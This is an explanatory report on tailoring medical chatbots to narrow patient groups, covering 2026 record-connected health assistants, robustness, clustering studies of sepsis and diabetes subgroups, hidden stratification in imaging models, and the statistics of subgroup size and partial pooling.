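# Personalising medical chatbots to narrow patient groups while keeping them robust across contexts

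## Tailoring a medical chatbot, and what it means for it to be robust

A medical chatbot is a computer program that answers health questions in ordinary conversation. Many people use a general-purpose chatbot for this, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Others use one that a company or hospital has fitted to a particular kind of patient. Tailoring is any change that fits a chatbot to a subgroup of patients or to a single patient, and personalisation is tailoring to a single patient. A subgroup is a set of patients who share characteristics that matter for their care, such as adults with type 2 diabetes who inject long-acting insulin.

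Advice for the average patient is often slightly wrong for the patient who asked, which is the reason to tailor a chatbot to a narrower group. But people outside that group use the same chatbot, and tailored answers may serve them worse than general ones would. Either choice affects many people. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. TechTarget's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT Health to all adult U.S. users* cites a survey by KFF, an American health-policy organisation, in which 29% of adults used AI for medical questions, up from 17% two years earlier.

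### Four places to tailor

Such a chatbot is built on a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and calculates the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine the probabilities. In training, the developer runs the model on an enormous body of text and gradually adjusts the weights so that the words that actually came next become more probable. Later training on conversations and on people's ratings of answers turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions.

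The chatbot draws its answer *y* from a distribution *p*(*y* | *q*, *c*, *d*; *θ*), where *q* is the question, *c* is whatever the input contains about the patient and the chatbot's role, *d* is any documents a search has added, and *θ* is the model's weights. A developer can tailor *c*, *d* or *θ*, or decide which questions reach the model.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, *θ*. The developer takes the general model (the model before tailoring) and trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a few thousand questions from insulin users with answers by diabetes nurses. The model then uses the altered weights for every answer, whoever asks, and some of the general model's abilities may weaken or vanish (forgetting).

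To change *c*, the developer or the patient places text before the question, and the model's weights stay the same. The text may be a profile ("58, type 2 diabetes, 24 units of long-acting insulin at bedtime"), a memory saved from an earlier chat, or an assigned role, such as an instruction to answer as a diabetes educator. Deleting the text restores the general model.

With retrieval, a search program picks the passages from a collection of documents that best match the question and adds them to the input as *d*. Tailoring here means choosing the collection, for instance one clinic's insulin protocols. Like a profile, the passages are part of the input, but the program picks them afresh for each question, so it can miss the right passage or return one about the wrong sort of patient.

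A developer can limit who may use the chatbot and for what, and refer everybody else to a clinician, without changing how the chatbot calculates its answers. Software can enforce some of these limits, such as a filter that intercepts questions about pregnancy and gives a phone number. Others appear only in the terms of use, which do not stop a pregnant woman from getting an answer.

### The record-connected chatbots of 2026

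Consumer products now mix these methods. *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* describes a category of patient-facing systems that combine what the user types with data from wearable devices and, if the user connects them, health records. An early example, a health coach for Fitbit users built on Google's Gemini model, entered public preview in October 2025. OpenAI followed on 7 January 2026 with a separate health space inside its chatbot, announced in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare and a Health AI assistant from Amazon One Medical came out the same month, according to TechTarget's *More patients use AI chatbots. Is this a patient safety risk?* (2026). Amazon's assistant connects patients who report urgent symptoms to clinical care. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, had meanwhile put misuse of AI chatbots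 at the top of its annual list of health technology hazards. Microsoft previewed Copilot Health in March, according to Axios' *Microsoft previews Copilot Health AI tool* (2026).

On 23 July 2026, OpenAI opened its health product to American adults and stopped confining it to a separate space, because more than 70% of early users' health-related conversations were happening elsewhere in ChatGPT. ChatGPT can now use connected records to answer in any conversation, including one about where to eat. An Android version followed in November, still only for the United States, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora analiza la actividad física y salud en Android* (2026). At the start of December, OpenAI's help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, listed the product for free and paid plans on the web, iPhone, Android and desktop. It described the Android and desktop rollouts as unfinished.

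Microsoft, by contrast, keeps health conversations separate from the rest of its assistant, according to its *Introducing Copilot Health*. In August the product was still a preview for Microsoft 365 subscribers, according to Microsoft's *About Copilot Health*. TechTarget's *Athenahealth, Claude team up to let patients query their EHR data* reports that paying Claude users in the United States can connect records held by athenahealth, which supplies record software to clinics. OpenAI and Microsoft both state that their products are not for diagnosis or treatment.

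ChatGPT's health feature has something in all four places. OpenAI trains its models specifically on health, but for everyone's questions, so this does not tailor them to a subgroup. The patient's conditions, medications and family history form a profile, and memories from health conversations add to it. ChatGPT draws on the connected records when they seem relevant, which works much like retrieval and can miss relevant records in the same way. OpenAI tells users to type "@Health" if ChatGPT did not use their data when they expected it to. The limits are the age and country rules and the disclaimer about diagnosis.

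Some of the settings have changed since July. At launch, ChatGPT asked by default before using connected data, but the default is now a permission level named "Allow low-risk actions". OpenAI also promised in July not to train its foundation models on conversations that drew on connected data, whatever the user's settings. According to the December help page, it still does not train on the synced records themselves, but whether it trains on the conversations depends on the user's model-improvement setting. OpenAI may therefore use a patient's tailored conversations to train the models that everybody else uses, unless she switches that setting off.

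OpenAI reports that every GPT-5.6 model outperformed GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a test of difficult health tasks, and that physicians tested the connected feature before release. The benchmark result compares general models and does not measure whether a patient's records make the answers better or worse. The announcement includes no figures on that either. Independent researchers have tested how ChatGPT Health judges the urgency of a case.

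### One assistant, four patients

Suppose a clinic offers a chatbot for adults with type 2 diabetes who take long-acting insulin. In type 2 diabetes, the body still makes insulin but responds to it poorly. A long-acting injection, usually taken once a day, supplies a steady background amount. A patient writes that her blood sugar before breakfast has been 180 all week (in milligrams per decilitre, the unit used in the US) and asks what to do about her insulin.

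If her clinician has agreed that she may adjust her own dose, a good answer for her follows a common schedule. She adds two units, waits three days and repeats until her morning reading is between 80 and 130, and she lowers the dose if her blood sugar drops too low. The chatbot might add that losing some weight and eating less starch in the evening would help her.

Now a pregnant woman sends the same message. The usual upper limit for a fasting reading in pregnancy is 95, so the schedule stops too early, and she would think she was on target at 120. Three-day steps may also be too slow, since insulin needs rise steeply from mid-pregnancy and high glucose harms the foetus. The remark about losing weight is also wrong for her. She should phone her diabetes or maternity team.

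A man with type 1 diabetes makes almost no insulin, so he needs fast-acting insulin with meals as well as the long-acting kind. His high morning blood sugar may come from too small a dose at dinner, in which case extra long-acting insulin treats the wrong cause and can push his sugar too low overnight. The answer also leaves out ketone testing, which is probably the worse error. He has to test for ketones if he is vomiting or feels ill, because a shortage of insulin can make his blood dangerously acidic within a day (ketoacidosis). Advice for people with type 2 diabetes can omit ketones and still serve nearly all of them well.

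The last patient has an eating disorder. Some people with diabetes deliberately skip insulin because high blood sugar makes them lose weight, and if she is one of them, missed doses explain her 180. If she raises the dose and then one night takes all of it after eating very little, her blood sugar could fall far enough for her to lose consciousness. The tips about weight and starch directly reinforce her eating disorder.

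Only the man with type 1 diabetes falls outside the clinic's written definition of the subgroup. The pregnant woman and the patient with an eating disorder may both be adults with type 2 diabetes on long-acting insulin, so a filter on diagnosis would not exclude them. They still count as out-of-group because in-group performance means performance on the patients the tailoring was meant for, and whoever tailored this assistant did not have them in mind.

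### Robustness

A robust chatbot gives these four people different answers. Robustness means that answers stay correct when the context changes, and change only when a clinically relevant fact changes. Context covers who is asking, their wording and language, the clinic, and any other illnesses.

Let *x* stand for the clinically relevant facts about a patient, *z* for everything else about the situation, and *A*(*x*) for the set of answers that a competent clinician would accept for a patient with those facts. The chatbot is robust if its answer lies in *A*(*x*) for every combination of *x* and *z* that occurs in use. It can fail by reacting to something in *z*, as when a typing error changes the recommended dose, or by not reacting to *x*, as when the chatbot leaves the target at 130 for a pregnant patient. Consistency alone is weak evidence of robustness, because a chatbot that replied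 "add two units" to everyone would pass any test that varied only the spelling.

Sorting facts into *x* and *z* takes medical judgement. Typing errors nearly always belong in *z*, but a suddenly garbled message from someone on insulin may be a symptom of low blood sugar.

The chatbot also has only the facts in its input. If the pregnant woman does not mention her pregnancy, the chatbot should ask a question or state whom its advice applies to. AP's *What to know before asking an AI chatbot for health advice* describes an Oxford University study in which chatbots identified the condition 95% of the time from a full written case. But the study's 1,300 participants, given hypothetical conditions, made no better decisions by chatting with a chatbot than by using an online search or their own judgement. They often left out facts that the chatbot needed. The study dates from 2024 and is weak evidence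 of how today's models would score, but a newer model does not by itself stop people from leaving things out.

It helps to keep apart the kinds of change that a chatbot may or may not withstand.

A chatbot's advice for a patient should stay the same when the wording of the question changes, for example when it contains misspellings, is in another language, or comes from a daughter asking on her father's behalf. A connected profile makes the daughter's question harder to answer because the profile describes her rather than her father, so OpenAI tells users to keep other people's health information in a separate account or project.

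A medical chatbot's answer should often change with the patient population, for example when patients are pregnant or have kidney disease. Failing kidneys clear insulin more slowly, so doses have to be raised more cautiously.

Clinics differ in their units, stock and staffing. For example, a blood glucose reading of 180 milligrams per decilitre is 10 in the millimoles per litre that British clinics use. A chatbot that processed a bare "10" as milligrams per decilitre, the American unit, would misinterpret it as a nearly fatal low.

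Medicines, patients and software all change over time. European regulators approved a once-weekly insulin in 2024, and a schedule that adjusts the dose every three days makes no sense for a weekly injection. OpenAI warns that a patient's record may still list a drug she has stopped taking. Products also change quickly, and a January 2026 test of ChatGPT Health examined a different setup from the one Americans use now.

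Success with one kind of change is weak evidence of success with the others. Xie and colleagues suggest that current systems may remain vulnerable to data shift, where the data in use differ from the training data, and to errors in reasoning about the order of events, particularly with incomplete or device-dependent records. Their viewpoint article relies on other people's studies, so it gives a reason to test for these weaknesses but does not measure them. They also point out that the same function can carry different risks in different patient populations, as in the diabetes example.

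### Three claims about what tailoring does

The usual fear, stated as a testable claim, is that a tailored chatbot performs better than the general model within its target group but worse outside it. This report calls that the trade-off claim. A second possibility is that tailoring can improve performance in both groups. For example, training on insulin questions might teach a model to ask which type of diabetes the user has, which would also help a patient with type 1 who is outside the target group. A third is that both models fail in new contexts for reasons unrelated to tailoring, such as a patient never mentioning that she is pregnant.

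Invented scores, in per cent of acceptable answers, show how the claims differ:

| Claim | General model, in-group | Tailored model, in-group | General model, out-of-group | Tailored model, out-of-group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off | 80 | 90 | 75 | 60 |
| Both improve | 80 | 90 | 50 | 60 |
| Both fail in new contexts | 80 | 90 | 60 | 60 |

The tailored model has the same scores in every row, so a drop from 90 to 60 in a study that tests only that model is consistent with all three claims. To distinguish between the claims, researchers also have to test the general model on the same out-of-group patients.

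If the trade-off claim holds, a clinic can protect the pregnant woman by sending her question to the general model. But if both models fail on it, switching models doesn't help, and she needs a person to answer.

Each claim may hold in some cases but not others. Tailoring might worsen the chatbot's answers when it changes the model's weights but not when it uses a profile, or it might harm one outside group while helping another. An out-of-group score of 60 could be the average of 75 for the man with type 1 diabetes, 75 for the patient with an eating disorder and 30 for the pregnant woman, so each of them needs a separate score.

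## How patient subgroups arise and why they keep getting smaller

Before a developer can score a chatbot separately for the pregnant patient and the man with type 1 diabetes, someone has to think of them as belonging to separate groups. A clinician may already have described such groups in writing, or a program may find groups in patient data. Other groups arise only from whose data the developer happened to have, and nobody has named them.

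### Groups that clinicians define

Most subgroups start as a written rule, such as a diagnosis, a stage of disease, an age band, a trial's inclusion criteria or a device's approved use. A clinician can check each part of the rule against the patient. *The 15th Anniversary of Life*, a review of sepsis trials, gives the example of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure. Doctors divide it into mild, moderate and severe using fixed cut-offs for how well oxygen passes from the lungs into the blood.

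A cut-off is easy to apply but somewhat arbitrary for patients close to it. The Swedish study *Novel subgroups of adult-onset diabetes and their association with outcomes* (Ahlqvist, Storm and colleagues, 2018) classified patients who had a certain antibody by their level of C-peptide, a by-product of making insulin. Patients below 0.3 nanomoles per litre had type 1 diabetes, and those at 0.3 or above had latent autoimmune diabetes. Patients at 0.29 and 0.31 therefore get different diagnoses, though their bodies are probably working in much the same way.

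Trials usually study a narrower group than everyone with the diagnosis. *Disease progression and treatment response in data-driven subgroups of type 2 diabetes* (Dennis, Shields and colleagues, 2019) gives the entry rules of two large drug trials. ADOPT took newly diagnosed people aged 30 to 75 who had not yet taken a diabetes drug, with fasting glucose between 7 and 13 millimoles per litre and no sign of kidney impairment. RECORD took people aged 40 to 75 with a body mass index above 25 and moderately raised blood sugar, and also excluded those with kidney impairment. Neither trial provides direct evidence about a woman of 80. If a chatbot recommends a drug based on these trials, the same age limits apply to the evidence for its recommendation, even if its developer never recorded them.

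Each criterion added to a subgroup's definition can only remove patients. The insulin clinic's written definition combines several criteria, and its dosing schedule adds another because it suits only patients who are allowed to adjust their own dose.

### Groups that a program finds

In cluster analysis, a program proposes patient groups from a table with one row per patient and one column per variable, such as age or blood pressure. The table has no column giving each patient's group, because nobody knows yet which groups there are.

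The analyst first chooses the variables, then fills in missing values with estimates and puts the variables on one scale, usually by subtracting each variable's average and dividing by its standard deviation (a measure of how widely the values spread). Without scaling, the units would determine which patients look alike. Ages differ by tens of years, whereas HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the past few months, differs by a few percentage points, so age would count for far more than HbA1c.

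The most familiar method, *k*-means, treats patients as alike if the straight-line distance between their scaled values is small. The analyst picks a number of clusters, *k*, and the program places *k* centres among the patients. It assigns each patient to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its patients, and repeats both steps until nobody changes cluster. This reduces the total

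Σ ‖*xᵢ* − *μ*(*i*)‖²

where *xᵢ* is the list of scaled values for patient *i*, *μ*(*i*) is the centre of her cluster, and the sum runs over all patients.

A mixture model instead assumes that the patients come from *k* overlapping populations, each with its own distribution of values:

*p*(*x*) = *π*₁*f*₁(*x*) + … + *πₖfₖ*(*x*)

Here *π*₁ is the share of patients in population 1 and *f*₁ is the distribution of values in it. The program estimates both and then calculates each patient's probability of belonging to each population. A patient near the border between two populations might have probabilities of 55% and 45%, whereas *k*-means would assign her to one cluster. Latent class analysis uses a model of this type.

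The lowest total squared distance that *k*-means can achieve between patients and their cluster centres falls as *k* rises, and it reaches zero when every patient has her own cluster, so a closer fit alone doesn't justify adding a group. Analysts therefore choose *k* using scores that penalise extra groups, such as the Bayesian information criterion, or that measure separation, such as silhouette width, which compares a patient's distance from her own cluster with her distance from the next nearest. They also repeat the analysis on random samples of the patients and check that the same people keep ending up together. But *k*-means will divide patients into four groups whenever *k* is set to four, even if they vary smoothly, with no gaps between groups.

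### Four kinds of sepsis

Sepsis is life-threatening organ damage caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. Patients with sepsis vary widely, which may be one reason so many treatment trials have failed. Seymour, Kennedy and colleagues (2019), in *Derivation, Validation, and Potential Treatment Implications of Novel Clinical Phenotypes for Sepsis*, looked for groups among 20,189 cases at 12 Pennsylvania hospitals. They used 29 variables, including age, vital signs and blood tests, with the most abnormal value from each patient's first six hours in hospital. They ran *k*-means on repeated samples and chose four clusters, partly because a fifth or sixth improved the fit very little. Latent class analysis also supported four. They then repeated the clustering on 43,086 later cases from the same hospitals.

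| Phenotype | Share of first dataset | Typical features | Deaths within 28 days, 2010–2012 | Deaths within 28 days, 2013–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 33% | Fewest abnormal tests | 5% | 9% |
| β | 27% | Older, more chronic illness, poor kidney function | 13% | 11% |
| γ | 27% | More inflammation, higher temperature | 24% | 9% |
| δ | 13% | Low blood pressure, liver damage | 40% | 29% |

The sizes and features of the clusters were similar in both periods, but the death rates were less stable. In the first dataset, γ patients were about five times as likely to die as α patients, but in the second the two groups had the same risk. Only δ had a death rate clearly different from the others in both datasets.

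Seymour and colleagues also examined whether the effect of treatment might depend on phenotype. They started with a trial that had found no benefit from early goal-directed therapy, an intensive protocol for treating septic shock in the first hours. They resampled its 1,341 patients to simulate thousands of trials with different mixes of phenotypes. The therapy showed a benefit in 35% of simulated trials when most patients were α, and harm in more than 60% when half were δ. If these results hold, the best treatment depends on the phenotype. However, every simulated trial reused the same patients, so any chance pattern among them recurs throughout the simulation. In two other trials, they found no statistically significant difference in treatment effect between phenotypes.

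Seven years later, Yoon, Sjöholm and colleagues (2026) attempted a direct replication in *Multicenter Validation of Clinical Sepsis Phenotypes*, applying the method to 48,246 patient encounters in Stockholm, Oxford and Oslo. They sorted the patients twice, first by the nearest of the original American cluster centres and then by the nearest of four new centres calculated from local data. If the four phenotypes were the same everywhere, the two sortings should nearly match. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.32 in Stockholm, 0.37 in Oslo and 0.40 in Oxford. When they sorted the Stockholm patients by all four sets of centres, only 41% got the same phenotype every time.

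Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the records. In the original American data, 21 of the 29 variables lacked more than a fifth of their values, while in Oslo only five did. The European researchers had no count of immature white cells, so they substituted the share of neutrophils, a related but different quantity. They also fixed the number of clusters at four and did not test whether another number would suit European patients better. These differences don't make the phenotypes fit for practical use, because any hospital that adopts them will have its own gaps and substitutes. However, patients assigned to δ using the American cluster centres still had the highest death rate, at 44% in Oslo and 21% in Oxford.

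A weaker check is to assign new patients to the nearest published centre. Demerle and colleagues, in an abstract for the *40th International Symposium on Intensive Care & Emergency Medicine* (2020), did this for 549 new patients at 12 Pennsylvania hospitals and assigned 27% to α and 25% to β. This check is much easier to pass because every patient has a nearest centre, so it would sort people into four groups even if the groups were an accident of the first dataset.

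Other analysts have divided sepsis differently. *Clinical Sepsis Phenotypes in Critically Ill Patients* reports that Knox and colleagues had already found four clusters among 2,533 intensive-care patients in 2015, one marked by liver disease and another by shock with low oxygen and confusion. *Aiming for precision* describes how Bhavani and colleagues used only the course of each patient's temperature and also found four groups, including one with abnormally low temperatures. *Derivation of a novel clinical phenotype of sepsis in critically ill patients* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2026) has since added another set, based on 25 variables. The choice of variables seems to shape the groups at least as much as the disease does. A hospital that adopted both Seymour's phenotypes and Bhavani's would have to divide its patients among 16 combinations.

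### Five kinds of diabetes

The diabetes clusters have held up better. Ahlqvist and colleagues analysed 8,980 newly diagnosed adults in Scania, in southern Sweden, using only six variables, which they chose because diabetes develops when the body can no longer make enough insulin to meet its needs. The variables were age at diagnosis, body mass index, HbA1c, the presence of the antibody, and separate estimates of how well the pancreas produces insulin and how strongly the body resists it.

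*K*-means cannot properly handle a yes/no variable such as the presence of the antibody. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore used a second clustering method for all six variables, and ran *k*-means only on patients without the antibody. They also analysed men and women separately to check the results for each sex against the other.

The researchers found five clusters of patients. Severe autoimmune diabetes, the group with the antibody, made up 6.4% of patients. Severe insulin-deficient diabetes (17.5%) looked similar but lacked the antibody. Patients with severe insulin-resistant diabetes (15.3%) were heavy and responded poorly to insulin. The two mild forms were obesity-related (21.6%) and age-related (39.1%). When they resampled the patients 2,000 times, the resulting clusters overlapped with the originals by more than 80%, and three other groups of patients in Sweden and Finland gave similar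 results.

Cluster membership also predicted complications. After adjustment for age and sex, patients in the insulin-resistant cluster had more than three times the risk of moderate to severe kidney disease of those in the age-related cluster, although their blood sugar was reasonably well controlled. Ahlqvist and colleagues did not claim that the clusters had different causes or were the best classification. They did not know whether patients near the edge of a cluster could move to another over time, and their patients were mostly northern European.

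Dennis and colleagues repeated the analysis on 4,003 participants in the ADOPT trial and got recognisably the same five clusters. They also mention similar clusters in a Chinese population and a small, mixed American one. A Danish study that added diabetes duration as a variable found five different groups.

Dennis and colleagues then compared the clusters with simpler information. Age at diagnosis alone explained 9% of the variation in how fast blood sugar worsened, while the clusters explained 8%. The difference was much larger for kidney disease. Predictions based on the clusters correctly identified which of two patients would develop the disease sooner 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 90% for predictions based on a single measurement of kidney function at the start.

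The kidney comparison is slightly biased against the clusters. Dennis and colleagues counted a patient as having kidney disease once her kidney function fell below 60 on a standard scale, so someone who started at 62 needed only a small decline to qualify. ADOPT had also excluded people whose kidneys were already impaired. But the clusters were also less useful for choosing drugs. Some drugs did work better in particular clusters, yet a model that used sex, age, body mass index and HbA1c directly chose better for individual patients, since assigning patients to clusters discards their exact values.

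### Groups that nobody named

A developer can also tailor a model to a subgroup by accident. The 12 hospitals in Seymour's study belonged to one health system in one state, yet the γ phenotype made up 23% of sepsis cases at one and 50% at another. The δ phenotype's share ranged from 5% to 23%. Even if the phenotypes describe patients only roughly, the patients at these hospitals clearly differed. Training a model on one hospital's records fits it to that hospital's mix of patients and to how its staff order tests and write notes.

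The users of an app select themselves in a similar way. Suppose the insulin clinic trains its chatbot on messages that patients sent through its website. The people who wrote them had an account, were comfortable writing in English and felt well enough to type. A man who dictates four words into his phone in the middle of the night may meet every medical criterion for the clinic's intended subgroup, but few of the training messages resemble his. Clustering studies of blood tests cannot show how much this worsens the answers he gets, so that has to be tested separately.

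An average score can hide the problem completely. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term hidden stratification for data containing unrecognised subsets that affect a model's performance. Its best-known case is a model for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Overall, the model had a 0.87 chance of rating a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, in line with the published figure for a model of this kind.

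A radiologist then reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition and that is easy to see on an X-ray. In the test images, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain. The model scored 0.94 on those and 0.77 on the rest. It had apparently learned to rely on the drain, so it did worse on untreated patients, who were the ones in danger.

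In another of their examples, a model for detecting hip fractures found 98.1% of 643 fractures and missed about 12. It found 91.1% of the 81 fractures in one part of the thigh bone's neck and missed about seven. An eighth of the fractures therefore accounted for more than half of the misses, and a hospital that looked only at the overall figure would have no reason to suspect this.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues attribute such gaps to rare subsets, unreliable labels, subtle signs, or misleading shortcuts the model has learned, such as the drain. All of their evidence comes from X-ray models, but an average can hide a chatbot's failures in the same way, and the causes have counterparts in chatbots. For instance, pregnant patients are rare among insulin users, and a missed insulin dose may show up in a message only as a vague remark.

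They compare three ways to look for hidden subsets. Experts can list the subsets in advance and label the test cases, but this finds only the subsets they think of. A reviewer can search the errors for patterns, as the radiologist did, but may overlook a rare one. A program can also cluster the cases by the model's internal representation of them. This worked quite well for the collapsed lungs, where drains were present in 17% of the cases in a cluster with many errors and 84% of those in a cluster with few. It hardly separated the subsets in a set of bone and joint X-rays.

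Researchers still consider finding these subgroups an open problem. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the subsets where a model fails often do not match the patient attributes developers have on file. Clustering also has a limitation, which *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes as a paradox. Training encourages a network to discard details that should not matter, but those details may define the failing subset. For a chatbot, such a detail might be a patient's way of writing, such as leaving out verbs. Medical records have no field for this, so a developer who breaks scores down by age, sex and diagnosis will not see that group.

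### How quickly the groups shrink

The obvious response is to divide the patients by more attributes, but this quickly shrinks the number of patients in each group. Each yes/no attribute doubles the number of possible combinations, or cells, so eight attributes produce 2⁸ = 256 cells. With 10,000 patients, the average cell has about 39.

Thirty-nine patients are too few for a precise score. If 80% of the answers in a cell are acceptable, the usual margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, so the true figure could easily be 70%. With all 10,000 patients, the margin is less than one point.

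Real cells are also far from equal. Suppose the eight attributes are medical conditions, each of which affects 10% of patients independently of the others:

| Conditions a patient has | Number of cells | Expected patients in each cell | Expected patients in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4,305 | 4,305 |
| One | 8 | 478 | 3,826 |
| Two | 28 | 53 | 1,488 |
| Three | 56 | 6 | 331 |
| Four or more | 163 | Fewer than 1 | 50 |

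Over 40% of the patients are in a single cell, and most of the 256 cells have few patients or none. The sparse cells contain the patients with several illnesses, for whom general advice is most likely to be wrong.

In practice, conditions are not independent, and subgroup sizes are still uneven. Some combinations are much more common than in the table, because conditions such as high blood pressure and kidney disease often occur together. Others, such as pregnancy at 75, essentially don't occur.

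Collecting more data helps less than one would hope. Three more yes/no attributes multiply the number of cells by eight, so the developer would need 80,000 patients to get back to 39 per cell. The record-connected chatbots supply many more attributes than that, and thirty yes/no facts from a patient's record make over a billion cells, enough to put nearly every patient in a cell of her own. Tailoring to a subgroup has then become personalisation, and the cell contains no other patients on whom to test the advice.

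### When a subgroup is worth tailoring to

*Machine learning derivation of four computable 24-h pediatric sepsis phenotypes* quotes five conditions from DeMerle and colleagues for patient groups used to guide a trial. The groups should be clinically relevant, biologically plausible, "nonsynonymous" (roughly, more than a new name for a known group), responsive to treatment and reproducible. Biological plausibility matters less for a chatbot, since people who read with difficulty need answers in simpler words even though they share no particular biology. A group justifies tailoring if it recurs in new data, the chatbot can tell who belongs to it, and membership changes the right advice.

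The sepsis phenotypes failed the recurrence condition in Europe. Testing for recurrence requires deriving the groups again in new patients from elsewhere, because assigning those patients to the existing cluster centres always appears to succeed. The same caution applies to models built on a group. *Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions* (Konigorski, Vedder and colleagues, 2026) cites models that predicted treatment outcomes well within one schizophrenia trial but did no better than chance in others.

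As a group gets smaller, a larger share of the patients assigned to it don't belong, even if the method of assignment stays equally good. For example, a chatbot's questions might correctly identify 90% of a group's members and correctly exclude 90% of everybody else. If half of all patients belong to the group, 90% of the people the chatbot places there are members. If only 5% belong, then out of 1,000 patients it correctly places 45 of the 50 members, but it also places 95 of the 950 others. Only 32% of the people who get the group's tailored advice are then members.

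Whether that is acceptable depends on the benefit *G* of tailored advice to a patient who belongs in the group and the harm *L* to one placed there by mistake. If *p* is the share of patients placed in the group who belong there, tailoring does more good than harm when *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*). If the benefit and harm are equal, *p* has to exceed 50%, so 32% is not enough. If a mistake does three times as much harm as a correct placement does good, *p* has to exceed 75%.

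A small group can still be useful if membership is easy to establish. Pregnancy is uncommon among people with type 2 diabetes, but one question usually identifies it. The diabetes clusters are larger but much harder to use in a chat, because Ahlqvist's method needs an antibody test and a C-peptide measurement, and few patients could supply either. Konigorski and colleagues argue that a model trained on millions of people cannot work out which subgroup a person belongs to without data from that person, and a new user has not provided any yet. A person's subgroup assignment can also go out of date. *Clinical subphenotypes and molecular endotypes in sepsis* notes that many sepsis groupings rely on measurements from a single time point, usually admission.

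Belonging to a subgroup also has to change the advice. Two groups can have very different risks of dying and still need the same treatment. Even where the best treatment does differ, as it did to some extent between the diabetes clusters, a few facts about the patient may guide the choice better than the group label. A diabetes chatbot would probably do better to ask for a patient's age, weight and latest blood results than to work out which of five clusters she is in.

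By these standards, people with an untreated collapsed lung are an excellent subgroup. Every hospital sees them, a radiologist can recognise them from one image, and they may need treatment immediately. Yet no clustering study proposed this subgroup, and the developers of the X-ray model had no label for it.

A group may also need its own rule even when it is too small to learn from. The insulin clinic might see six pregnant patients a year, far too few to train or test a model on. But maternity specialists have already worked out glucose targets for pregnancy from data on many more women, and the developer can use those.

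## When a model built for a subgroup predicts better, and when it does not

Specialists have not worked out the right numbers for most subgroups, so a developer has to estimate them from patient data. The developer can use only the subgroup's patients, who most resemble the next patient but may be few, or average over the much larger population, which may give the wrong number for that patient. The subgroup's data is more likely to give the better estimate when the subgroup has many patients and they differ a lot from everyone else.

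Most of the direct evidence comes from clinical prediction models, which are simpler than chatbots. These models take a fixed list of facts about a patient, such as age and blood results, and calculate the probability of an outcome, such as recovery. Researchers can check the prediction against what happened to the patient, whereas somebody has to judge whether a chatbot's answer was acceptable.

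### The break-even sample size

Suppose the insulin clinic wants to estimate how many patients in a subgroup will have an episode of low blood sugar in their first month on the dosing schedule. It has records for *n* patients in the subgroup and for thousands of patients overall.

The clinic could estimate the rate as the share of the *n* patients who had an episode. This estimate is right on average, but chance makes it too high in some samples and too low in others. Its expected squared error is *σ*²/*n*, where *σ*² is the variance of a single yes/no outcome (the rate multiplied by one minus the rate).

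Alternatively, the clinic could use the rate among all its patients. Chance hardly matters with thousands of patients, but the estimate misses by *δ*, the true difference between the subgroup and the population. Its squared error is *δ*², and collecting more records does not reduce it. The subgroup's own data therefore give the better estimate when *σ*²/*n* < *δ*², or

*n* > *σ*²/*δ*²

With a rate near 30%, *σ*² is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the subgroup differs from the population by five percentage points, *δ*² is 0.0025 and the break-even point is 84 patients. Because *δ* is squared, doubling the difference to ten points cuts the break-even point to 21 patients, while a difference of two points raises it to 525.

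The average cell in the eight-attribute example has 39 patients. If its true rate differs from the population's by five percentage points, an estimate from the cell's own data has an expected squared error of about 0.0054, against 0.0025 for the population's rate. The typical errors are 7.3 and 5 percentage points, so the clinic gets a better estimate by using the population's rate, even though the subgroup really is different.

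### Partial pooling

The clinic does not have to choose one source or the other. Partial pooling takes a weighted average:

estimate = *w* × (subgroup's observed rate) + (1 − *w*) × (population's rate)

The best weight depends on how much subgroups usually differ from the population. Let *τ*² be the between-group variance, which is the average of *δ*² over all the subgroups. The expected squared error of the weighted average is then *w*²*σ*²/*n* + (1 − *w*)²*τ*², and it is smallest when

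*w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²/*n*)

If *τ*² is 0.0025, the observed rate in a subgroup of 39 patients gets a weight of about 0.32. If 16 of the 39 (41%) had an episode and the population's rate is 30%, the pooled estimate is 33.5%. Its expected squared error is about 0.0017, lower than with either source alone.

| Patients in the subgroup | Typical error, subgroup's data only | Typical error, population's rate only | Weight on the subgroup's data | Typical error, partial pooling |
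|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5 points | 5.0 points | 0.11 | 4.7 points |
| 39 | 7.3 points | 5.0 points | 0.32 | 4.1 points |
| 84 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points | 0.50 | 3.5 points |
| 500 | 2.0 points | 5.0 points | 0.86 | 1.9 points |

Partial pooling helps most around the break-even point. With 10 patients in the subgroup, it predicts only slightly better than the population's rate, and with 500 it predicts only slightly better than the subgroup's own data.

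These calculations treat the population's rate as known exactly, which is nearly true with 10,000 patients, where the typical error is half a percentage point. They also assume that patients' outcomes are independent and that future patients will resemble past ones. Squared error penalises underestimates and overestimates equally, although underestimating the risk of low blood sugar is more dangerous.

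The break-even formula depends on *δ*, which nobody knows. If the clinic knew *δ*, it could add it to the population's rate and would need no data from the subgroup. A developer can therefore use the formula only as a guide to how finely to divide patients, by guessing plausible differences. Partial pooling needs only *τ*², which she can estimate, given enough subgroups, from how much their observed rates vary beyond what chance would produce.

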